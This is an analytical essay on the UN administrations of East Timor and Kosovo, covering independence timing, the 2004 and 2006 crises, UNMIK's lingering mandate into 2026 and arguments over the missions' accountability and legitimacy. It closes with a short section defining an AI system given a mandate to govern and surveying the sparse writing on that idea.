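The Assembly chose 20 May as the date for independence five months before it finished the constitution. The party that became Fretilin was founded on that day in 1974, and the choice had little to do with whether the new ministries would be working by then. UN officials tracked how many civil servants and police officers they had recruited, and they designed the support mission for after independence around the gaps. Nobody proposed to make independence itself depend on recruitment.

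This worked because nobody with power over the outcome wanted a different one. By then even Indonesia had given up its claim.

### An assembly that became a parliament

The Constituent Assembly then turned itself into the legislature, as the election regulation allowed. The constitution limited later parliaments to 65 members but let the first keep all 88. Voters did not elect a parliament until June 2007, almost six years after they had elected the assembly to write a constitution. Fretilin's share of the vote fell from 57 per cent in the first election to 29 per cent in the second.

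There were decent reasons for skipping a second election. It would have cost money and delayed independence, which most people wanted soon, and Fretilin would very likely have won again in 2002. Namibia's constituent assembly, elected under UN supervision in 1989, had become its parliament in the same way. But East Timor's assembly members were deciding whether to keep their own seats, and many voters had apparently not understood that the assembly could become the parliament. Vieira de Mello could have required a new election within a year or two of independence. This would have had few drawbacks, and it would have let voters judge Alkatiri's government before its worst crisis.

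### The crisis of 2006 and whether the UN left too early

Both of East Timor's security forces were formed under UNTAET. The army began in 2001 with former guerrillas, many of them from the eastern districts, while the police took in several hundred men who had served in the Indonesian police. The two forces distrusted each other, and after independence the interior minister built up heavily armed police units that the army saw as rivals.

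In early 2006 soldiers mainly from the west of East Timor complained of discrimination and left their barracks. The army dismissed almost 600 of them in March, more than a third of its strength. A demonstration in their support turned violent in late April. On 25 May, after a ceasefire, soldiers shot dead eight unarmed police officers whom UN staff were escorting out of their headquarters. Nearly 40 people died in the crisis and about 150,000 fled their homes. Australian-led troops came back, Prime Minister Alkatiri resigned in June, and in August the Security Council created a new mission, UNMIT, with up to 1,608 police officers. The UN ran policing again for several years, and UNMIT stayed until the end of 2012.

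By Annan's test, East Timor was clearly not ready in 2006, because its armed services had fought each other. It is harder to say whether UNTAET should have governed for longer, because the UN stayed after handing over power in 2002. Its support mission started with up to 5,000 soldiers and 1,250 police, and it controlled policing until May 2004. The Council withdrew the last peacekeeping troops in 2005, although Annan had recommended keeping a small backup force, and the fighting began less than a year later.

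A longer period of UN government would also have met resistance, judging by the protests of 2000. The faults in the army and police came from decisions about whom to recruit and who would supervise them, some of which UNTAET made itself. With more time it might have corrected them, but nothing in its record suggests that it had noticed the problem.

UNTAET seems to have given up governing at about the right time, but the Council seems to have withdrawn the soldiers too early, though even the second point is uncertain. A small force could have protected the police officers on 25 May, but it could not have repaired the relationship between the army and the police. In Kosovo two years earlier, a much larger force had failed to protect people.

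### "Standards before status" in Kosovo

Kosovo's leaders wanted independence, Serbia rejected it, and the Council had left the question open. In April 2002 the administrator, Michael Steiner, told the Council that Kosovo would have to meet a set of standards before anyone discussed its final status. UNMIK published a fuller version in December 2003, under his successor Harri Holkeri. It covered eight areas:

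- democratic institutions
- the rule of law
- freedom of movement
- the return of displaced people and the rights of minorities
- the economy
- property rights
- dialogue with Belgrade
- the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil emergency body made up largely of former KLA fighters

The policy, known as "standards before status", gave Albanian politicians a reason to treat Serbs better and postponed the question of Kosovo's status, on which the Council was certain to disagree. In November 2003 the United States and its partners promised to review progress in mid-2005.

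The test of Kosovo's readiness had serious defects. UNMIK assessed the results, but its administrator controlled the police, the judges and public property under the reserved powers, so UNMIK was judging Kosovo's elected ministers on work it did itself. Belgrade could also worsen the results by refusing dialogue or by telling Serbs not to return or take part in institutions. Economic progress depended partly on settling Kosovo's status, since investors hesitated to buy property in a territory that might end up in either of two countries. Passing the test would lead only to a discussion of Kosovo's status, with no promise about the result.

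### The riots of March 2004

UNMIK was already unpopular when violence broke out on 17 March 2004. A Serb teenager had been shot near Pristina two days earlier, and Serbs had blocked a main road in protest. Then three Albanian boys drowned in the river Ibar. Albanian media reported that Serbs had chased them into the water, but investigators could not confirm this.

About 50,000 people took part in riots across Kosovo over two days. Nineteen people died, 11 Albanians and eight Serbs, and more than 900 were injured. About 4,000 people, most of them Serbs, had to leave their homes. Crowds also attacked Roma and Ashkali families and damaged or destroyed around 30 Orthodox churches and monasteries.

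KFOR had more than 17,000 soldiers in Kosovo at the time. Human Rights Watch investigated that year and found that international forces had failed to protect minorities in many places. In the village of Svinjare, a few hundred metres from a French base, crowds burned all the Serb homes. In Prizren, German troops did not deploy to protect the old Serb quarter and its churches, though UN police asked for help. Elsewhere, soldiers and police evacuated residents and left their houses to the crowds.

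Some governments had forbidden their troops to control riots, and few of the soldiers had the training or equipment for it. UN police could request KFOR's help but could not order it. The forces deserve some credit for the evacuations, which probably reduced the number of deaths. But protecting minorities was the best justification for the administrator's reserved control over security, and in March 2004 he could not protect them.

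### From Eide's review to Ahtisaari's plan

Annan asked Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat, to assess what had gone wrong. In 2004 Eide advised him to drop "standards before status", because the policy had lost credibility, and to concentrate on a few urgent standards. In 2005 Eide carried out the promised review and found that Kosovo had made real progress in building institutions, much less in establishing the rule of law, and very little in creating a society in which Serbs could live normally. He still recommended starting talks on final status, because there would never be a good moment and waiting longer was unlikely to help. The Council agreed in October 2005.

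Kosovo had therefore not met the standards, but the process moved on anyway. The riots helped bring this about by convincing several governments that UNMIK could not hold the situation indefinitely, and many Serbs concluded that the rioters had won. But those governments had promised the 2005 review four months before the riots. Eide's reasoning was also sound on its own terms, because the standards depended on cooperation that was harder to get while Kosovo's status was unsettled. Still, moving on when the standards had not been met made any later test of this kind hard to believe.

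Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, led the talks for the UN from early 2006. After about a year the two sides had not moved on the main question, and he told the Council in March 2007 that further negotiation would be pointless. He considered a return to Serbian rule unworkable and continued UN administration unsustainable, so he recommended independence under international supervision. Serb-majority municipalities would have wide powers of their own, and an international representative would be able to annul laws and dismiss officials who broke the settlement. UNMIK would close after 120 days. Vetëvendosje had organised its February march against this plan because it wanted independence without supervision.

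Russia held that any settlement needed Serbia's agreement. Western governments withdrew their draft resolution in July 2007 because they expected a Russian veto, and another round of talks failed by December.

### The declaration of 2008 and the court's opinion

On 17 February 2008, 109 members of Kosovo's Assembly voted for a declaration of independence, while the Serb members stayed away. In it, Kosovo's leaders accepted the obligations in Ahtisaari's plan, including the supervision that the Security Council had not been able to agree on. A group of states that had recognised Kosovo oversaw the arrangement and ended it in September 2012.

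UNMIK had rejected acts of the Assembly before, but the administrator, the German diplomat Joachim Rücker, took no action against its declaration of independence. To annul it, he would have had to confront most of the population and the governments that supplied most of KFOR's soldiers, so he probably had no real choice.

His silence mattered in court. At Serbia's request, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the declaration, which the question attributed to Kosovo's provisional institutions, was in accordance with international law. On 22 July 2010 the judges held by ten votes to four that it had not violated international law. Their argument had three main steps:

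1. General international law does not prohibit declarations of independence.
2. Resolution 1244 set up an interim regime and did not reserve the decision on final status to the Security Council in terms that bound Kosovo's leaders.
3. The authors had not acted as the provisional institutions, whose powers UNMIK had limited. They had acted as representatives of the people of Kosovo, outside the framework of the UN administration.

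For the third step the judges relied partly on Rücker's silence. They reasoned that he had a duty to act against the Assembly when it exceeded its powers, so his silence suggested that he did not see the declaration as an act of the Assembly. Dissenting judges objected that the same elected members had met in the same place under the same president. The dissenters' argument is stronger, because the majority treated inaction that probably had political causes as if it were a legal opinion. The majority's reasoning would also let an elected body escape the limits on its powers by announcing that it is acting in another capacity.

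The opinion is also narrow. The judges did not decide whether Kosovo was a state, whether its people had a right to secede, or whether other countries were right to recognise it. Each government could therefore keep the position it already had, and most did.

### Why UNMIK still exists

UNMIK lost its governing role in 2008 without any change to its mandate. Kosovo's authorities took over most functions under their new constitution, and that November the Council accepted an arrangement for EULEX to work in Kosovo without taking a position on the territory's status. The Council has never agreed to end UNMIK, whose mandate has no expiry date.

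The mission's present work has little to do with governing. In a United Nations (2026) report covering the six months to mid-March, Secretary-General António Guterres described 52 events at a community centre in Pristina, training for 40 mediators, support for local youth councils, and help developing a hiking trail between a Serb village and an Albanian one. In his concluding observations, he gave no end date for UNMIK and no conditions for closing it.

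UNMIK has been shrinking because the UN is short of money. Peter Due, the mission's head since January, told the Security Council in April that it had cut its filled posts by almost 30 per cent during the UN's financial crisis and was adjusting its operations after a staffing review in late 2025 (Due 2026, *Security Council Briefing on UNMIK*). The proposed budget for 2026–27 is 8.6 per cent smaller, at a little over $40 million. The American delegate put the saving at about $4 million and the staff at roughly 300 civilians and eight military officers, according to the UN's transcript of the meeting, which is also the source for most of the positions below.

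| | What it wanted in April 2026 | What it would accept as the end of UNMIK's task |
|---|---|---|
| United States | closure, and deeper cuts until then | lasting peace and capable institutions, which it thinks Kosovo has |
| Kosovo | closure, or an office to help it join the UN | a functioning state, which it says it already is |
| Britain | a strategic review of role, responsibilities and funding | not stated |
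| France | to keep the mission, with savings | normal relations between Serbia and Kosovo |
| China | to keep it, with adequate funding | a solution acceptable to both sides that respects Serbia's territorial integrity |
| Russia | no cut in budget, staff or Council meetings | a solution that the Serbs accept |
| Serbia | a stronger mission | full implementation of resolution 1244 |

Positions had hardened somewhat since the previous autumn. The United Nations' *For Kosovo's Future, 'No Alternative' to Normalizing Relations between Belgrade, Pristina* reports that in October 2025 the United States called for a drawdown of a "bloated" mission, while Slovenia and Denmark were open to a review. Britain argued that money should not go to "legacy missions with outdated mandates", according to the UK government's *The UK calls on member states who have not yet done so* (2025).

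The Council met again on 20 October 2026. *SHBA-ja godet fort në OKB* (2026), a report in the Kosovo newspaper Zëri, quotes the American delegate, Tammy Bruce, as saying that nobody could pretend UNMIK had a considerable role in governing Kosovo. She argued that continuing the mission after its work was done could harm vulnerable groups. *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën* (Sufaj, 2026) reports that Britain again asked for a review, while France and China supported keeping UNMIK. Russia's ambassador called the situation fragile and objected to KFOR's plans to adjust its troop presence. Serbia's foreign minister, Marko Đurić, defended the mission as a place to hear people whose experiences international reports reduce to a few cautious lines, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN envoy warns of Kosovo tensions but welcomes end to deadlock*.

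Bruce was right about the mission's role in government, and Guterres's description of its work supports her. But Serbia and Kosovo probably argue so hard over a mission of 300 people because its existence keeps resolution 1244 in daily use, including the clause on Yugoslavia's sovereignty. They care less about its mediators and youth councils. Kosovo's foreign minister, Glauk Konjufca, told the Council in April that efforts to fit his country's institutions into a "status-neutral or UN-derived framework" were unacceptable. Serbia wants to preserve that framework for the same reason.

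Opponents of closing UNMIK can block a Security Council decision, but no state has a veto over the budget, because the General Assembly approves it. The United States and Britain can therefore press to shrink the mission but cannot close it. Russia evidently sees the risk, since it objects to cuts in staff and money as firmly as it would to closure. UNMIK will probably become gradually less useful to the minorities it is supposed to help, and still be unable to close.

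### Who decides that people are ready

How well Kosovo's politics worked in 2025 and 2026 depends heavily on the test used. Kosovo held three parliamentary elections in 16 months, and the Assembly elected a president only in October 2026. The electoral commission twice refused to certify the Serbian List, the main Serb party, before the December 2025 election. A complaints panel overruled the commission, and the party won nine of the ten seats guaranteed for Serbs. The Constitutional Court also ruled against the governing majority over the choice of a Serb deputy president of the Assembly. Kosovo does fairly well on Annan's test, because the losers in these disputes went to courts and complaints bodies.

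Kosovo would probably still fail Steiner's standards. Guterres reported in April that 29,516 displaced people had resettled in Kosovo since 2000, of whom 12,889 were Serbs, while about 200,000 displaced people from Kosovo were living elsewhere in the region. *Security Council discusses Kosovo in New York today* (2026) summarises his next report, which also covers allegations that police had mistreated detainees and describes the return of Serb judges and prosecutors to Kosovo's courts as stalled. These are serious failings, but the UN did not solve the problem of Serb returns during the nine years it governed, and about 300 staff without authority over the police or courts will not solve it now.

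In East Timor the elected Assembly and the Security Council agreed on the date of independence, with hardly any test of whether the country was ready. In Kosovo UNMIK set the standards to be met and judged whether they had been met. Eide advised setting that assessment aside, and Ahtisaari recommended supervised independence, which the Council could not adopt. Members of Kosovo's Assembly then declared independence themselves, and more than a hundred governments have since recognised it. Kosovo still has no seat at the UN, because new members need the Council's recommendation and Russia can veto it.

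When the permanent members disagree, the outcome depends on whether the original mandate continues or expires without a new decision. UNMIK continues by default. The UN mission in Western Sahara, which monitored a ceasefire and never governed, needed regular renewal. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft on its future, and a Russian proposal to extend it for a year failed to get nine votes. The mission ended at midnight the next day after 35 years, without holding the referendum it was created to hold (Radio Generation, *UN mission closes as Western Sahara's independence referendum remains unfulfilled*, 2026).

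A similar disagreement closed one UN mission and has kept another open for 18 years after it stopped governing. Letting a governing mission's mandate expire would be dangerous in the first months, when nobody else can run the hospitals or pay the police, but it becomes much safer once voters have elected an assembly that can take over. Kosovo elected one in November 2001. In 1999 the Council could have agreed that the administrator's powers would lapse a fixed number of years after such an election unless the Council voted to renew them. Russia and China might well have rejected that clause because it would have pointed towards independence. The Council included no such clause and agreed on no other way for the UN's rule to end.

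## The argument that the administrations were unaccountable

Many critics of the two missions conclude that the UN had no right to govern as it did. Their argument has four steps:

1. Those who govern should answer to the people they govern.
2. The administrators answered only upwards, to the Secretary-General and the Security Council.
3. Nothing else made up for this.
4. Their rule therefore lacked legitimacy.

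Willner-Reid's student thesis, *Post-Colonial Governments of Leading Strings* (2006), gives a good reason to take the argument seriously. One would expect a government without elections to have unusually strong accountability of other kinds, but the UN's governments seem to have had unusually little.

### Trusteeship as a justification

Defenders of the missions can reply that they governed as trustees. A trustee manages something for people who temporarily cannot manage it themselves, and does not need their approval for each decision. On this view, outsiders may govern a territory where local rule has collapsed, provided they do so temporarily and for the inhabitants' benefit. Kosovo and East Timor in 1999 seem to meet these conditions. Courts and public services had stopped working, and no local leader had won an election that all sides recognised. Such an election took time to organise,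 and hospitals and other services had to be run until then.

The idea is much older than the UN. Willner-Reid quotes the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company. In 1861 Mill defended what he called a government of leading-strings, after the straps that hold up a child learning to walk. He thought some peoples needed a "parental despotism" that had force but seldom used it, and only as a means of "gradually training the people to walk alone". Willner-Reid finds that the UN missions rested on much the same assumptions, though no one at UN headquarters would have used Mill's language.

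Ralph Wilde, an international lawyer, objects to international administration because of this ancestry. In a 2001 article that Willner-Reid quotes, he calls it colonialism "in a new guise", which lets the same process continue without the opprobrium that colonial rule had come to attract. Goldsmith (2005), in *We, the Redeemers*, puts the number of people under colonial rule at some 750 million at the end of the Second World War and under a million by the end of the century. The UN began governing the two territories when colonial rule had almost disappeared. A friendlier article, carried by Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the UN, accepted that UNTAET was benevolent but still called it "an exercise in benevolent colonialism".

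The comparison with colonialism is unfair in some respects. UNTAET cost member states a great deal of money and ended within three years, and the agreement behind East Timor's vote provided for UN rule if voters rejected autonomy. A practice can also descend from colonialism without being wrong. But Wilde's point weakens the trusteeship defence, because colonial governments also claimed to rule for the inhabitants' benefit and judged for themselves whether they were doing so. Good intentions are therefore a poor reason not to hold a ruler accountable for the results. In a foreword to Chesterman's book, quoted by Goldsmith, Vartan Gregorian similarly writes that a benevolent autocracy "is, after all, still an autocracy".

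The defence explains why an administrator may govern without the inhabitants' consent, but not why they should have no way to complain. Someone whose trustee mismanages an inheritance can usually go to court. Under Article 87 of the UN Charter, the inhabitants of a trust territory could petition the UN about the state that governed them, and the UN could send visitors to inspect the territory. The UN arranged nothing equivalent when it governed Kosovo and East Timor itself.

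The trusteeship argument also fits 1999 better than later years. After Kosovo's voters elected an Assembly in November 2001, it was harder to justify the administrator's control of the railways by pointing to the collapse of local rule. Even in 1999, local rule had collapsed less completely than UN officials believed. Chesterman writes that political life continues when formal state structures fall apart, and people exercise power through informal structures instead.

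### Answering to the Council or to the inhabitants

Strictly speaking, the administrators were accountable, since Annan could replace them and the Security Council received reports on their work. Critics object that they answered to the wrong people. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) helps explain why the two sides so often argue about different things.

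They distinguish two ideas of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account. In the delegation model it is whoever entrusted them with power, and in the participation model it is whoever their decisions affect. A national election satisfies both, because the voters grant the power and also live under it. International organisations have no such election. World Bank officials can correctly say that they answer to the governments that created and fund the Bank, while campaigners correctly complain that it does not answer to the poor people its loans affect.

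Grant and Keohane also describe a trustee version of delegation, which fits an administrator well. A trustee has discretion and is not expected to do whatever the people who appointed him would have done. He can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within his powers and served the purposes for which he was given them. A public outcry against Kouchner or Vieira de Mello therefore does not by itself prove abuse.

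This supports the defenders up to a point, but Grant and Keohane's main reason for accepting less than democracy at the global level does not apply here. They argue that the world has no defined public. If everyone affected by a decision had a right to take part, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. In Kosovo and East Timor the people concerned were the residents of a small territory, all subject to the administrator's laws, and the UN later registered them to vote. East Timor's residents even had some claim under the delegation model, because their votes in 1999 had helped bring about the UN government.

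Grant and Keohane list seven ways of holding the powerful to account in world politics. In the two territories, these came to the following.

| Mechanism | Who could use it | What it amounted to |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | the Secretary-General | he could replace an administrator, without any published grounds or procedure |
| Supervisory | the Security Council | it received reports, and in East Timor it also had to renew the mandate |
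| Fiscal | the General Assembly and donors | they approved or withheld money |
| Legal | courts | little, because of immunity; Kosovo's Special Chamber ruled on privatisation |
| Market | investors | they could stay away |
| Peer | other international bodies | criticism from the OSCE and the Council of Europe |
| Public reputation | press, campaigners, residents | embarrassment |

Residents with a privatisation dispute could go to the Special Chamber. Otherwise, they could try to embarrass the administration. Only people in New York and donor capitals could impose real sanctions, and their oversight was not very strong either. The Security Council relied largely on the Secretary-General's reports about an administrator he had appointed himself.

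The claim that administrators answered *only* to their superiors needs some qualification, because they could not govern without local cooperation. In Kosovo, Kouchner reversed his decision on which law applied when Albanian judges refused to follow it. In East Timor, Vieira de Mello shared his cabinet with East Timorese after the protests of 2000, and later conceded that the mission's early attempts to consult had failed. Howard (2013), in *State-building through neotrusteeship*, quotes him as saying that UNTAET had to "feel our way, somewhat blindly" towards a better strategy, and wasted several months doing so.

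For Grant and Keohane, accountability requires that others have a recognised right to judge power-holders by agreed standards and to impose sanctions on them. They would class the ability to make an administrator's job impossible as pressure rather than accountability, like the bargaining and threats that constrain states. The difference matters because pressure favours people who have something the administrator needs, as Albanian judges and the CNRT's leaders did. The Serbs detained in 2000 had little leverage and resorted to a hunger strike, and the Roma families in the lead-contaminated camps had almost none.

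### Press, donors and monitors

Defenders can also point to the scrutiny the two missions received, which was more than many governments tolerated in 1999. Journalists, human rights groups and local institutes published a great deal about them, often with figures and documents. Most of what is now known about executive detention comes from the OSCE, which was part of UNMIK's structure.

*The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, an article that applies accountability theory to the Security Council, names two conditions for accountability. Those who hold the powerful to account must have information and be able to impose sanctions. The monitors mostly had the information, but they could not impose sanctions and had to hope that someone who could would read their reports. UNMIK's complaints bodies had the same weakness. The critics are therefore close to right that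 nothing made up for the missing accountability, though publicity sometimes forced a change, as when UNMIK created a commission after the Ombudsperson's report on detention.

Donors could impose sanctions on the administrations. Gusmão used this power when he threatened to stay away from the Lisbon conference, which would have embarrassed UNTAET in front of the governments whose money it needed. But donors answer to their own taxpayers and often prefer projects that are popular at home, so their sanctions protect the inhabitants only when the two groups' interests coincide. Chesterman adds that much of the money donors promise arrives late or never. They pledged $880 million for Cambodia in June 1992 and had paid out $200 million by the time the new government took office in September 1993.

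Richard Caplan, a scholar of international relations, sees more promise in ombudspersons. Vogel (2006), reviewing Caplan's book *International Governance of War-Torn Territories*, summarises his view that they can provide a critical element of oversight without taking away the sweeping powers an administrator needs. Kosovo is a hard case for this view, because UNMIK frequently ignored the Ombudsperson there even though he had an independent voice and a broad remit. An oversight body that leaves every power intact depends on the administrator's willingness to listen, and he would prefer not to hear complaints from the people who most need protection.

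### What the leading critics object to

According to Vogel, Caplan agrees with the critics that transitional administrations answer to the governments and institutions that supply their mandate and money. This tempts them to rely on approval abroad when they lack it locally, and rewards them for running services efficiently instead of teaching local people to run them. UNTAET kept most of its early staff in Dili, which fits this description fairly well.

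According to Caplan, an international administration paradoxically has to use undemocratic methods to build a democracy, and it can do so only if enough of the population accepts it as fundamentally legitimate. He treats this acceptance as a condition of success rather than proof of a right to rule, but he does not conclude that such missions are illegitimate.

Chesterman's criticism is about means and ends, and he finds three contradictions between them:

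- **The means are inconsistent with the ends.** Benevolent autocracy is supposed to produce self-government, and officials make this worse by pretending that local people are in control.
- **The means are inadequate.** Foreign governments lose interest quickly, so there is too little money and too few troops. He contrasts Afghanistan with Kosovo, which received 25 times as much money per head and 50 times as many troops, and thinks the gap goes some way towards explaining Afghanistan's modest progress with democratic institutions and its economy.
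- **The means are inappropriate.** International officials sometimes demand standards that the territory cannot sustain. The Red Cross ran the national hospital in Dili and handed it over almost a year before independence. It had to choose between an abrupt drop in care after it left and lowering standards early, when some patients would suffer for it.

The hospital also raises a problem of accountability that Chesterman does not discuss at length. Reasonable people could disagree about how good a hospital should be if the next government cannot afford it. In most countries voters have at least an indirect say in that choice, but in East Timor foreigners made it for the patients it would affect.

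Chesterman calls for clarity about a mission's goal, how the relationship between foreign and local officials will change over time, and how much foreign governments will have to commit. He also thinks a UN government should expect and welcome criticism, though some staff took it for ingratitude. He asks whether a period of foreign autocracy can lead to legitimate and sustainable self-government. A review of his book in the Wilson Quarterly summarises his answer as a tentative yes, if the mission has a realistic plan and enough troops, time and money.

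His main institutional proposal is that the Security Council set up a committee for each administration, modelled on those that monitor sanctions. This would be an improvement, because diplomats would have to discuss the mission regularly. But the committees would make the administrations more accountable to their superiors at the UN, where accountability was already strongest, without giving residents of Pristina any more say.

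Joel Beauvais, whose 2001 article on UNTAET has "benevolent despotism" in its title, defines the mission by its combination of UN government and the strategic aim of an independent state. These two tasks conflict. An official who wants the water supply fixed quickly will do it himself, but preparing people for independence means letting them do it, perhaps badly. *Peacekeepers as nation-builders (2001)* traces the neglect of the second task to UNTAET's origins in peacekeeping, which left it with a short timetable, centrally recruited staff who did not need local expertise, and no initial structures for local participation. On this account, much of UNTAET's lack of accountability came from peacekeeping habits.

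That article recommends separating peacekeeping from government in future missions. Howard recommends nearly the opposite, arguing that East Timor's single, UN-led structure worked better than Kosovo's division of tasks among the UN, the EU, the OSCE and NATO. The two recommendations can be reconciled, because a mission with one chain of command can still recruit its governing staff differently from its soldiers, offering longer contracts and requiring some knowledge of the language. UNTAET could not require its staff to speak Portuguese, Tetun or Indonesian.

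### Whether good results are enough

Some defenders judge the administrations more by what they achieved than by who could hold them to account. Howard points out that by independence, East Timor's rice and corn production had recovered to pre-1999 levels, school enrolment was well above its pre-1999 level, and the country had five hospitals and 64 community health centres, new or rebuilt. She cites a World Bank report which found that countries typically take 15 to 30 years to recover from this kind of fragility, and which called East Timor's progress remarkable by comparison.

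Her account of Kosovo is bleaker. The territory had received over $14 billion in foreign assistance, the most per head of any such operation. The UN organised large-scale rebuilding, including homes for about a sixth of the population, and adopting the Deutschmark kept inflation low. But when she wrote in 2013, unemployment had been above 40 per cent for more than ten years.

It is hard to hold the UN administrators responsible for some of these results, good or bad. East Timor's economy grew by more than 10 per cent a year in the five years before 2013, but by then UNTAET had been gone for a decade, the country had been through the crisis of 2006, and it was receiving oil money. Kosovo's economy suffered because its status was unsettled, which no administrator could change.

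The return of refugees is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of Kosovo's refugees came back before Kouchner signed his first regulation, because Yugoslav forces had left and KFOR had arrived. Serb returns are a better measure of how Kosovo's new institutions treated minorities, and few displaced Serbs have come back. Returns to East Timor from the camps in West Timor depended partly on Indonesia, which was responsible for safety there.

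The elections were an achievement in both places, and losing parties generally accepted the results. Chesterman warns against reading too much into this, since Bosnia had held more than half a dozen elections by 2003 without getting a workable government. The elections also did not make the UN accountable, because Kosovo's voters could replace a prime minister but not Haekkerup, the UN administrator.

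Under Grant and Keohane's trustee model, results count because a trustee defends his decisions by showing that they served the purpose of his office. But someone other than the trustee has to assess those results, and totals can leave out a lot about how individuals were treated. A new clinic in one district does not justify an administrator's decision to keep a man in custody after judges had ordered his release.

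The conclusion that the missions lacked legitimacy seems too broad if it covers everything they did. The case for some UN government in 1999 was strong, and weak accountability does not refute it. The critics have a stronger case about particular powers, such as executive detention, and about the years after elections, when UNMIK could have submitted to independent review at little risk but chose an advisory panel instead.

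### What opinion surveys show

Critics and defenders both cite polls, though polls measure acceptance, which is separate from the right to rule. The UN Development Programme commissioned a long series of them in Kosovo. The percentages below, from Bislimi and Hetemi (2011) in *Public Pulse Report*, are the shares of respondents who said they were satisfied or very satisfied.

| Satisfied with | Sept 2005 | June 2006 | Dec 2006 | Dec 2007 | Sept 2008 |
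|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNMIK | 34.5 | 30.5 | 28.0 | 27.7 | 25.4 |
| the administrator | 69.8 | 70.5 | 43.6 | 39.6 | 18.4 |
| the elected Assembly | 59.0 | 45.4 | 25.6 | 36.7 | 46.0 |
| KFOR | 84.3 | 81.0 | 77.5 | 83.7 | 84.2 |

The pollsters redesigned the question in June 2007, so the last two columns are not strictly comparable with the others. Satisfaction with UNMIK had collapsed by early 2004, and the figures from 2005 show a partial recovery at a low level. *Kosovo Loses Patience with UN as Economy Flags* (Jennings 2005) still reported a poll in which 75 per cent were dissatisfied with the mission, shortly after someone had fired three armour-piercing bullets at equipment on the roof of its headquarters.

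People in Kosovo do not seem to have judged institutions mainly by their accountability. KFOR was the most popular institution in the table throughout, although its foreign soldiers were immune from local courts, the Human Rights Advisory Panel had no power to examine their conduct, and their commander detained people without a judge. The Assembly, which voters could replace, scored below UNMIK in December 2006. In June 2006, some months after UNMIK had removed its acts from the Ombudsperson's jurisdiction, the administrator was more than twice as popular as the mission he led.

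A more likely explanation is that people rated institutions by what they expected from them. Most Albanians saw KFOR as protection against the return of Serbian forces. They expected jobs and independence from the politicians and UNMIK, and got neither for years. If so, the polls are poor evidence for either the critics' argument or the missions' right to govern.

The averages also mostly reflect the Albanian majority. Crabtree, in *UN, EU Viewed Far More Positively by Kosovar Albanians Than Serbs*, reports a Gallup survey from February 2007 that asked whether the UN mission was fair and impartial. Just over half of the Albanians said it was, compared with 8 per cent of Kosovo's Serbs. The Serb sample was only 257 people, with a margin of error of seven points, but the gap is far too large for sampling error to explain. The survey also suggests that many Albanians thought UNMIK was fair even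 though they were dissatisfied with its work. The Serbs had the most to fear from an administrator who favoured the majority, and they had few political means of influencing him, so their answer is probably better evidence about accountability.

Evidence from East Timor is much thinner. Howard cites a 2002 UN report in which almost 90 per cent of people said they were at or above their economic level before the violence of 1999, but this concerns household income, not opinions of UNTAET. Political events are better evidence of acceptance. East Timorese leaders protested loudly in 2000, but nobody set up a rival government, and by the end of the mission the elected ministers and Vieira de Mello were working together.

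### Comparing Kosovo, East Timor and Eastern Slavonia

The two administrators had similar legal powers, and UNTAET offered the inhabitants fewer ways to complain than UNMIK did. Yet UNTAET seems to have ended on better terms with the population. Chesterman attributes this to the East Timorese knowing they were heading for independence, while Kosovo's future stayed open. Caplan agrees that clear and appealing aims help a mission win local support. He also lists favourable outside conditions, the extent of the mission's powers and a unified structure as factors in success, and thinks that success has depended at least as much on circumstances as on what administrators did.

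Howard puts more weight on structure. She counts nine heads of UNMIK between 1999 and 2013, compared with one for the whole of UNTAET, and argues that nobody could tell who was in charge in Kosovo. One of her sources is Jacques Paul Klein, who ran the UN mission in Eastern Slavonia and mocked UNMIK's "pillars and poles". Chesterman also cites Klein when he argues for short, clear mandates. Klein knew the subject well, but both scholars rely partly on him, and he had his own successful mission to compare with UNMIK.

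The length of the missions may explain part of the difference. UNTAET lasted 31 months. In autumn 2002, when UNMIK was 39 months old, a majority in Kosovo still said they were satisfied with it, but its ratings then collapsed. If UNTAET had governed into a fourth and fifth year, its relations with the East Timorese might have gone the same way, particularly since the early protests against it came sooner than the collapse in Kosovo. Nobody can know, but comparing the two missions makes UNTAET look better partly because it was shorter.

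Two cases can disprove a general rule, but they cannot show how much each cause contributed to the result. Kosovo, for instance, disproves the idea that generous funding guarantees success, and KFOR's ratings disprove the idea that people never accept a power they cannot hold to account. Howard acknowledges the limitation, calling it a problem of degrees of freedom, meaning that there are more possible causes than cases. The territories differed in their final status, the unity of their leaders, the presence of a hostile former sovereign, the command of the troops and the size of the minority at risk. Any of these differences could explain the result. Howard chooses among them by tracing events closely, which is reasonable but leaves room for disagreement.

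Eastern Slavonia, a part of Croatia that the UN handed back to the Croatian government in January 1998, gives Chesterman some support because the mission had a clear mandate and ended in an orderly way. According to Willner-Reid, the parties had consented, the term was fixed at two years, and the mission had limited executive powers and no legislative or judicial ones. But the mandate led to a return to Croatian rule, which many local Serbs had fought a war to avoid, so clarity may have made the mission manageable without making its purpose popular. Eastern Slavonia also differed from Kosovo in consent, powers and clarity all at once, so we cannot separate their effects by comparing the two either.

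The three cases cannot show what an accountable UN government would have achieved, because the inhabitants could not overrule or remove the administrator in any of them. The closest to a test came in East Timor in September 2001, when elected leaders took over the cabinet and relations with UNTAET improved. But five weeks later the Assembly asked for independence on a fixed date, so it is impossible to say whether relations improved because the East Timorese had more control or because the UN was about to leave.

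## What the record suggests about an AI system given a mandate to govern

An AI steward is an AI system with authority to govern on behalf of people who keep, at least on paper, the right to withdraw that authority. Its decisions would bind people, as the UN administrators' regulations did in Kosovo and East Timor. Software that sorts returns for a tax office is not a steward, because officials still make the decisions and answer for them.

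Few people have written about giving an AI system a mandate to govern. The most direct treatment, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026), examines a limited governing role for a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people in nearly every field, and finds no established literature on the subject. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart 2024) considers a narrower job, in which rival governments let an AI system they both trust test each other's models without exposing their secrets.

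Simon Chesterman, who wrote a book on UN administration, now writes about AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025) asks who could restrain AI companies, and *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman 2026) asks whether the law should treat an AI system as a person. Neither work compares an AI system with a transitional administration, and the other authors do not either. The comparison therefore appears to be new, and no specialist has tested it.

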